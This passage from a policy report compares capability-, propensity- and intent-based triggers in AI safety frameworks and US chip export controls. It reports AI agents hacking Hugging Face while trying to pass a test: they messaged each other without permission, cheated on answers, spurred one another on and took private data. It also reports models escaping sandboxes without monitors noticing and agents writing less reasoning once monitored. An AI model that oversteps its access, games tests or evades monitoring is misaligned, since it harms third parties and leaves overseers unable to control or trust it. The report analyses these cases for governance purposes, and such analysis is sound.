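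A rule should probably reward low remaining ability rather than the size of a cut. Otherwise a developer could train an unusually dangerous comparison version to make its cuts look larger. Moonshot's modest reduction would make no difference under a limit of 50 per cent, so the company would have had little reason to make it. Under a limit of 85 per cent, the same reduction would free the model from restriction entirely, which seems too generous. Duties that increase gradually with ability would give the company some credit without exempting a strong hacking model.

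A regulator would also have to consider what attackers can already download. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so withholding K3.1 Pro alone might have prevented few attacks. An outside test would help confirm the comparison. NIST scored K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a different hacking test, and could run K3.1 Pro on it too.

### Outside testers and whistleblowers

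Outside testers can use better elicitation, choose scenarios the developer has not seen and ask for results it left out. Their access and contract limit what they can find and publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report itself. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, but a company with something to hide could use those powers.

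METR had much deeper access for its later study of research speed at Anthropic, but it still had to redact important evidence. A developer can also refuse access altogether. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had been able to test Mythos 5. A law that relies on outside testing would have to make access compulsory and limit the developer's control over what testers publish.

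Even preparing for an outside review can uncover mistakes. Anthropic had searched its hacking tests for cases where models reached the internet by accident, but the search missed a set of transcripts. It found these transcripts while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth case of unauthorised access.

Whistleblowers can reveal manipulation that testers might otherwise miss. Former employees of the blood-testing company Theranos told regulators that it had manipulated the tests meant to check its laboratory's accuracy. An engineer at an AI company would know if a manager had ordered staff to stop a test early or rename a project. Legal protection makes it safer to report this if it also covers disclosing confidential documents. Whistleblowing helps less when a model is sandbagging, because the staff may not know about the deception either.

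### Realistic tests, real use and model internals

An unannounced test gives a developer no chance to prepare a special version of its model. An authority could buy access as an ordinary customer, much as food inspectors buy samples from shops. But the model may still recognise an artificial task. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test.

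OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing unreleased models on samples of past conversations with real users. It announced this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026 (TechNews, *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險*, 2026). But past conversations contain few of the rare opportunities for serious harm, and none of the uses that people will find for new abilities.

Observing real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A regulator could likewise compare a model's test results with records of its work for customers. But those records exist only after release, they may contain private information, and a developer of open-weight models does not have them.

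Monitors can also miss misconduct in real use. UK AISI asked models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest environment succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, so monitoring can also reduce the available evidence.

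Examining a model's internals could help show whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Testers can identify internal activity associated with the idea of a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this work, and cites Anthropic's use of a similar technique on Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The method depends on finding the right signal, and suppressing it may disturb the model in other ways. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to run the experiment on a closed model, but anyone with enough computing power can run it on a model with open weights.

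## Which basis do the AI companies' safety frameworks use?

The largest AI companies already restrict their own models under safety frameworks. A framework usually specifies which finding triggers a duty and what evidence shows that the company has met it and can continue training the model or release it. Both matter when classifying a framework, because a company can use capability to decide when a duty begins and propensity to decide whether it has met that duty.

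None of the frameworks described here uses design intent as a trigger, which is unsurprising because a company that planned to cause harm would be unlikely to write a policy against it. Most duties concerning misuse are based on capability, but companies differ more on how to handle a model's own misconduct.

### Misuse by people

Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of such experts worldwide.

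Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also starts from capability when assessing risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For some risks it adds lower *tracked capability levels*, at which the harm could be significant but not severe. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google accepts the risk without needing evidence about the model's tendencies, because the model should lack the skills to cause such harm.

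OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks are also defined by capability.

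The first frameworks from Meta and Microsoft, both published in February 2025, followed the same pattern. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a defined catastrophic scenario, such as an automated attack on a well-protected company network. It planned to stop development if the risk was critical and to withhold release if the risk was high. Microsoft tracked abilities in weapons development, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and tested a model more deeply if early results suggested it might be dangerous. Both companies have since issued new versions.

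A company can meet these duties without removing the dangerous ability. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, protect the weights from theft and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Google may count a high refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards work, so a model's propensities can help meet a duty triggered by its capabilities.

Google may also consider what competitors have released. If another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. A competitor's release could therefore lead Google to lift restrictions on a model whose test results haven't changed.

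### Misconduct by the model

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends only partly on capability. A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage. A model that helps to train its successors inside an AI company might cross the threshold, but the same model would not if it were summarising letters for a small business. Anthropic calls the thresholds in this part of its policy "capability or usage" thresholds.

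Anthropic recommends that a developer meet the duty by making a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the developer may be able to argue mainly that the systems lack the skill. That argument weakens as the systems improve, and the developer will probably need to combine restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether the systems can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

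At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic also recommends arguing that nobody has "deliberately or inadvertently" trained the models with dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Deliberate training involves design intent, as when an employee secretly trains a model to serve them instead of the company. Anthropic recommends precautions against malicious insiders that cover even the chief executive. Training records could help expose a deliberate plot, but evidence of accidental goals would have to come from the model's behaviour or internal activity. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then do much of the risk analysis and could manipulate the evidence.

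These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. For misaligned systems, Anthropic itself plans to report on their capabilities, propensities and monitoring, and on the overall risk. At the automated-research threshold, it also plans to assess its models' behaviour systematically. It makes a firmer promise if it has a model that reaches this threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay development as needed while it believed it had a significant lead. Otherwise, worrying evidence about a model's propensities would not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop.

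Google has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its own deployment, and *stealth* is its ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both abilities that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control if no further safeguards are added. The level is based on capability, so a model can reach it without ever having misused these abilities.

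Google can use evidence about a model's propensities to meet the resulting duty in two ways. It can consider them when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. Or it can accept the risk of misalignment because the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a material risk, although it must still protect the model's weights adequately. This second route relies heavily on behavioural tests, which are weak evidence about rare tendencies.

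OpenAI defines loss of control partly by conduct. Its definition includes autonomous acts that would count as crimes such as theft or extortion if a person committed them. But its three tiers for this risk describe what a model can do:

- At Tier 1, a model has basic situational awareness when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting.
- At Tier 2, it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning.
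- At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Under these tiers, a model that could evade its monitors but never tried would rank as high as one that evaded them every day. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about AI systems improving themselves.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

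xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in setting numerical limits on behaviour. To address loss of control, xAI accepted deployment if a model's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. For misuse, it required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. xAI published a newer version of the framework in June 2026.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) measures whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe. Testers pressure the model to lie, for example by telling it to speak for a company and then asking about an embarrassing fact. They also ask about the same fact several times in neutral wording to find out what the model believes. If its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, they count the answer as a lie. A model that sincerely gets the fact wrong is inaccurate but not dishonest. The researchers found that larger models were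 more accurate but not more honest.

A limit of 1 in 2 is very permissive, since a model could lie in 49 of every 100 cases and pass. xAI reported that Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent of cases and, in November 2025, that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied in 49 per cent. With 1,000 independent questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Grok 4.1 figure is about 46 to 52 per cent, so the test could not establish that the true rate was below the limit.

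Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows companies' safety policies, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The test mostly measures whether a model will tell a lie that its instructions encourage. A model could answer every question honestly and still sabotage a research project when nobody is questioning it, and a model that lies when told to act as a press officer may have no tendency to resist human control.

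Outsiders can run MASK to check whether xAI has kept to its limit, but they cannot check Anthropic's "strong argument" this way because it depends on someone's judgement of the evidence. However, MASK measures a behaviour only loosely connected to the danger. A better propensity limit would count attempts to deceive overseers or tamper with safeguards during realistic work, but such tests are much harder to build and score.

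### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which they had to attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. They worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without general internet access, but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

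The misconduct had begun two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note on that server asking others for a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages there too, although they were supposed to work separately, and some found a way to reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When heavy use by the agents crashed the server in early July, the people who dealt with it did not realise what the messages meant. They rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed.

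By 8 July, the agents had set up a new message board. Over the next few days, they shared login details that others had accidentally exposed online, found previously unknown security flaws, and took control of servers at Hugging Face. They also obtained a limited amount of private data. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

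The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but kept hacking because they believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

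Agents also influenced one another. One stopped because attacking an outside company seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore did not cover the training in May and June or the missed warnings from those months.

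### OpenAI's response

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights because of what the model had done. On 18 August, it announced wider changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. OpenAI said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training" and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework.

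The incident was only one reason for the changes. OpenAI had also found that Astra, which played no part in the incident, might have Critical hacking skills, and it confirmed this rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes them as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve. The pause was therefore partly the result of a capability trigger and partly a reaction to misconduct.

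Even so, the incident exposed a weakness in OpenAI's capability triggers. The company had rated Sol's hacking skill as High, and the framework's main duties at that level applied before release. The research model was never going to be released, and if its skill was also High, the framework's rule requiring safeguards during development would not have applied to it either. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have because the company wanted to measure what the models could do.

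The framework also did not track some relevant abilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research subjects that did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. When the framework appeared in April 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed its attention to misalignment in models used inside the company. But the post called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and noted that OpenAI had not said how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

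OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers of May 2026 might not have helped either. Tier 2 applies only to models that can reliably evade monitoring, but the agents did not need this ability because OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

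That estimate also supports a defence of capability triggers. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. This is a capability rule with a lower threshold, and it applies earlier. It would probably have exposed the attack in time if it had been in force in July, even if nobody had measured the models' propensities beforehand. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

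A rule like this must apply before testers have measured the new model's abilities, because a test can be the model's first opportunity to do harm. OpenAI could have relied on a forecast or results from a similar earlier model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the related point that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Evidence of propensity might have given a much earlier warning. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and communicated without permission more often as training went on. A rule that paused training when such behaviour rose above a limit could have stopped the run weeks before the attack. But OpenAI found the increases with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident, and its earlier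 monitors might have missed them.

The capability triggers in force were therefore insufficient, mainly because they applied too late and left important work unmonitored. Better capability triggers would probably have prevented this attack, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide when it was safe to resume training, since the model's skills would be the same after the pause as before it. To decide that, the company needed evidence that its security would hold or that the model would no longer try to break out.

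*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents got out of a sandbox in September and that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Its guidelines for this documentation cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

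OpenAI still supports capability as a basis. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" safety rules. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's measures for models used internally. OpenAI appears to want capability to determine which models the rules cover, and evidence about behaviour to help determine what it may do with those models.

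### One model sold with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, on 9 November 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is available to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access.

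If a capability rule applies to the underlying model, Fable and Mythos must face the same restrictions, and Anthropic would gain nothing under the rule by adding Fable's safeguards. If the rule applies to the product with its safeguards, Fable could qualify for lighter treatment. That seems sensible for misuse by customers, who can only use the model through those safeguards. A regulator would have to test how easily people can get around the safeguards, because the model behind them is as capable as Mythos.

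Rules about protecting model weights should be the same for the different products, because a thief would get the same model either way. Google's framework already has separate assessments for deployment safeguards and weight security.

Product safeguards may also do little about misconduct by the model itself. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not stop an agent from deleting a colleague's files. Fable 5.2, for example, still cheated on peralice's programming task. The relevant protections against such misconduct are the agent's instructions, its permissions and the monitoring of its actions.

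After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. A propensity rule based only on the bare model's behaviour would greatly overstate the product's danger in that test.

But OpenAI's own staff had been running the models without those protections. A rule that applied only to the product would not have covered the setting where the attack took place. A developer could pass the test with a well-protected version and then use an unprotected one for its own research.

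A rule should therefore require an assessment of each setting in which the developer runs the model, including its own tests. An authority could allow public access to Fable because of its safeguards, impose stricter conditions on Mythos customers, and require monitoring of the company's internal use. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the authority should assess the model without safeguards, since anyone could remove them.

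### Triggers and discharges by company

The table uses the 2025 versions for xAI, Meta and Microsoft. "Safeguards" includes both limits on use and protection of the weights.

| Company and risk | What triggers a duty | What can discharge it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: weapons | Capability | Strong argument that safeguards prevent misuse and theft (recommended) |
| Anthropic: misalignment | Reliance, access and moderate capability | Lack of capability, restricted access, monitoring, evidence of propensity (recommended) |
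| Anthropic: automated research | Capability, or faster AI progress probably due to automation | Safeguards, plus an argument that nobody trained in dangerous goals or that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophe (recommended) |
| OpenAI: weapons and cyberattacks | Capability | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| OpenAI: loss of control | Capability, in mostly exploratory tiers | Acceptable remaining risk; since August 2026, also stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training |
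| Google: misuse | Capability | Safeguards, judged partly against competitors' models |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Capability | Adequate security, plus either effective safeguards or evidence that harmful propensities are very unlikely |
| Google: automated research | Capability, or substantially faster AI progress through use of the model | Safeguards, judged partly by propensity |
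| xAI: loss of control | Planned deployment | Propensity: dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK |
| xAI: misuse | Planned deployment | Propensity: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Meta: weapons and cyberattacks | Capability to uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Safeguards that reduce the risk enough for release |
| Microsoft: weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Capability | Safeguards and an overall assessment of risk |

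## Which basis do export controls use, and what has happened under them?

Governments restricted exports by capability and by purpose long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS has repeatedly revised its limits on AI chips since 2022, often because companies had found ways round the previous version. The chip rules are therefore good evidence of how companies react to a threshold.

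### Lists and end-use rules

The Commerce Control List describes many items by their technical performance, such as how precisely a machine tool cuts or how fast a chip calculates. If an item fits a description, the exporter needs a licence to send it to certain countries, even if the buyer is harmless. This is a capability rule, and exporters can often apply it using the item's data sheet and simple arithmetic.

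End-use and end-user rules can apply to items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the buyer will use the item for a forbidden purpose, such as making chemical weapons, or if BIS has named the buyer on its Entity List. Selling ordinary pumps to a nerve-gas factory without a licence can therefore be illegal, even though nobody designed the pumps for making nerve gas.

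"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. This standard is close to recklessness in criminal law, but it concerns what the exporter knows about someone else's plans.

Buyers can evade an end-user rule by buying through a new company under another name. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

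### "Specially designed"

Many entries on the control list cover items "specially designed" for some function or product. Since October 2013, the definition of that term in section 772.1 of the EAR has relied mainly on facts other than the designer's purpose, despite what the term suggests. The definition first covers a wide range of items and then excludes some of them.

An item is covered if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described on the list. The regulation gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal that makes another device act, as a remote detonator does. Its short range and simple coding are not what a detonator needs, so it is not specially designed to set off explosives, even if someone could use it that way.

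The definition also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed item. That would include every screw in a controlled machine, so the definition releases a part or piece of software in any of these cases:

- the government has formally classified it as not needing this control;
- it is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire;
- it is equivalent in function, performance, form and fit to something used in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production;
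- its developer knew that it would also be used in uncontrolled products, or only in uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones;
- its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

These releases do not apply to complete products or materials. For those, the "peculiarly responsible" test alone determines whether an item is "specially designed", as BIS explains in its *Specially Designed FAQs*.

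The last two releases depend on what the developer knew, and the exporter must prove that knowledge with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent applications and contracts. Without such documents, the exporter cannot use either release, so a lack of evidence about intent counts against the exporter.

Suppose a firm makes a cooling fan for a controlled radar and also sells it for office servers. If the original design brief mentions both products, the fan is released from export controls. If the firm thought of servers only later, the fan can still be released once an uncontrolled server that uses it is in production. An exporter with poor design records can therefore rely on the server's production status, which officials can check today.

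The 2013 definition was part of a reform under President Obama that aimed to replace criteria based on design intent with objective ones. Under a pure intent test, two identical bolts could have a different legal status because their designers had different customers in mind. A part designed for a fighter jet could remain controlled decades later, even if every airliner used it. A company that had lost its old files could not tell whether it needed a licence.

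The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered replacing the phrase "specially designed" with detailed lists of items. It rejected this partly because doing so would take many years and require approval from the international groups that agree common control lists (BIS, 2012). It also wanted a catch-all term for military parts it was taking over from the State Department's arms list. The final rule lets exporters ask BIS to confirm that an item is not specially designed (reproduced by Justia, 2013).

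Some exporters thought the new definition was too broad. ION, which supplied equipment for seismic surveys, complained that it would make controls stricter for items already on the Commerce list. When someone later asked BIS to replace the phrase with technical parameters in its chip rules, BIS refused, saying it needed the phrase to define the intended scope.

The definition would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model. A model's skill at writing exploits may come from the same training as its skill at ordinary programming, so officials would struggle to say which of the model's properties were peculiarly responsible for its ability to write exploits.

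### Chips built to fit the limits

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of chips that could train advanced AI models. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two limits together. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the limit on communication between chips, a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The limit on calculation was:

*bit length of each operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800*

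Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions.

The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it modified its faster H100 in the same way and called it the H800. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia had to prevent buyers from restoring it with software.

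A slower connection between chips makes it harder to train a model on thousands of them at once, but engineers can partly compensate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in under two months. The A800 and H800 complied with the 2022 limits but still had much of the capability that worried BIS.

BIS revised the limits in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the transfer rate and kept the measure of calculation, under the name *total processing performance* (TPP):

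*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. BIS also added a limit on *performance density*:

*performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres*

The area includes only circuits made with the more advanced kinds of transistor. Without a density limit, a maker could sell many small chips that together matched one restricted chip, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. BIS said it meant the new limit to "preempt future workarounds".

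According to Mondaq, the main category covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second category covers slightly weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, these have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

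These limits made it much more expensive to stay just under a threshold. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need an area above 2,500 square millimetres to have a density below 1.6. That is about three times the area of the largest single chip that current equipment can print.

The table applies both sets of limits to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density | Restricted under 2022 limits? | Restricted under 2023 limits? |
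|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. Its TPP is about 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is just below 3.2. To meet these limits, Nvidia had to cut TPP by 85 per cent from the H100's level, whereas the H800 had kept all of it. A chip designed to fall just below a threshold can still be much less dangerous if the threshold measures the right thing.

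The H20 also showed that TPP leaves out memory speed. The chip reads from its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than a standard H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers questions, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights. The 2023 limits therefore restricted the H20's usefulness for training more than for running models.

In April 2025, the US government notified Nvidia directly that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, without first changing the published limits. In July, the government said that it would grant licences. Direct notice lets officials respond quickly to a redesigned chip, but a company that has followed the published rules can't predict such a notice.

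### The purpose test for data-centre chips

Purpose also matters under the chip rules. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from the density limits if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The exemption covers many chips for games consoles and personal computers, which are fast for their size, but not the most powerful ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

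A chip designer could abuse the exemption by describing a data-centre chip as something else. BIS responded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) by requiring factories that make or package certain advanced chips to presume that the chips exceed the main limits and are for data centres, unless there is acceptable evidence to the contrary or the designer has an approved status. In November 2026, BIS gave designers that are based in certain countries, or have parent companies there, fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change.

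As with "specially designed", a purpose test remains workable here because the company has to prove that its purpose is harmless. Honest firms bear part of the burden. In comments on the 2022 rule, one exporter warned that smaller companies would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade because they did not understand the requirements. BIS denied that the rule was too complex but simplified the calculation.

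### The position in late 2026

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews licence applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It previously presumed that it would refuse these applications.

Two chips that the rule names fall within the new limits. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia had designed earlier chips to fit the limits then in force, but the new limits appear to have been set to fit existing chips. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold, which still determines whether a chip needs a licence.

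A high score therefore no longer means almost automatic refusal, and other conditions matter more. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship at most half as many units to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers. Laboratories can test a chip's speed much more reliably than a model's hacking skill, because the chip's specification is fixed and the result doesn't depend on clever prompting.

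### Renting the chips

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. The licence requirement follows a company's headquarters, so it applies to a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary (Holland & Knight, 2026). But it did not apply if the firm rented computing power from a foreign-owned data centre. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing such access was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A commenter on the 2022 chip rule pointed out this gap.

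BIS narrowed the gap in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. A data centre also needs a licence if it later starts providing that much computing power to these companies.

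That limit equals about 760 H200 chips. One customer using all of them for 16-bit calculations at 40 per cent of full speed would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Using 8-bit calculations would roughly halve those times. The rule therefore allows a lot of ordinary work but makes it hard to train the largest models.

Data centre operators can already reduce their exposure by reorganising. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. A customer might then rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, though training one large model that way would be harder.

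The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. The exemption reduces false positives, but it depends on what customers do with the chips. A customer could describe a language model as part of a recommender system, and the data centre's operator might not see enough of the work to notice the false description.

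BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will send them on to other countries. Sales to American companies there are exempt if exporters report them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. If so, an accurate limit on performance would not have helped, because the problem was where the chips went.

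### The control on model weights

BIS also tried to restrict AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, put export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries, with exceptions for some companies based in the United States and close allies. The controls would not have covered foreign customers who sent questions to a model on an American server, because those customers would not have received the weights.

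Training compute was the main test, so the control did not depend on what a model could do in practice or on its developer's purpose. But it also took account of what was already available. It covered only what BIS called "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", which excluded any model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training used more than 10^26 operations.

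A developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company, but the exemption let it publish the same weights for everyone without one. BIS argued that the benefits of open models currently outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model above the threshold at the time. Published information is also generally outside the EAR.

The exemption for weaker closed models is easier to defend, since buyers could download a better model anyway. But it also let a foreign developer loosen American controls by publishing a powerful enough model.

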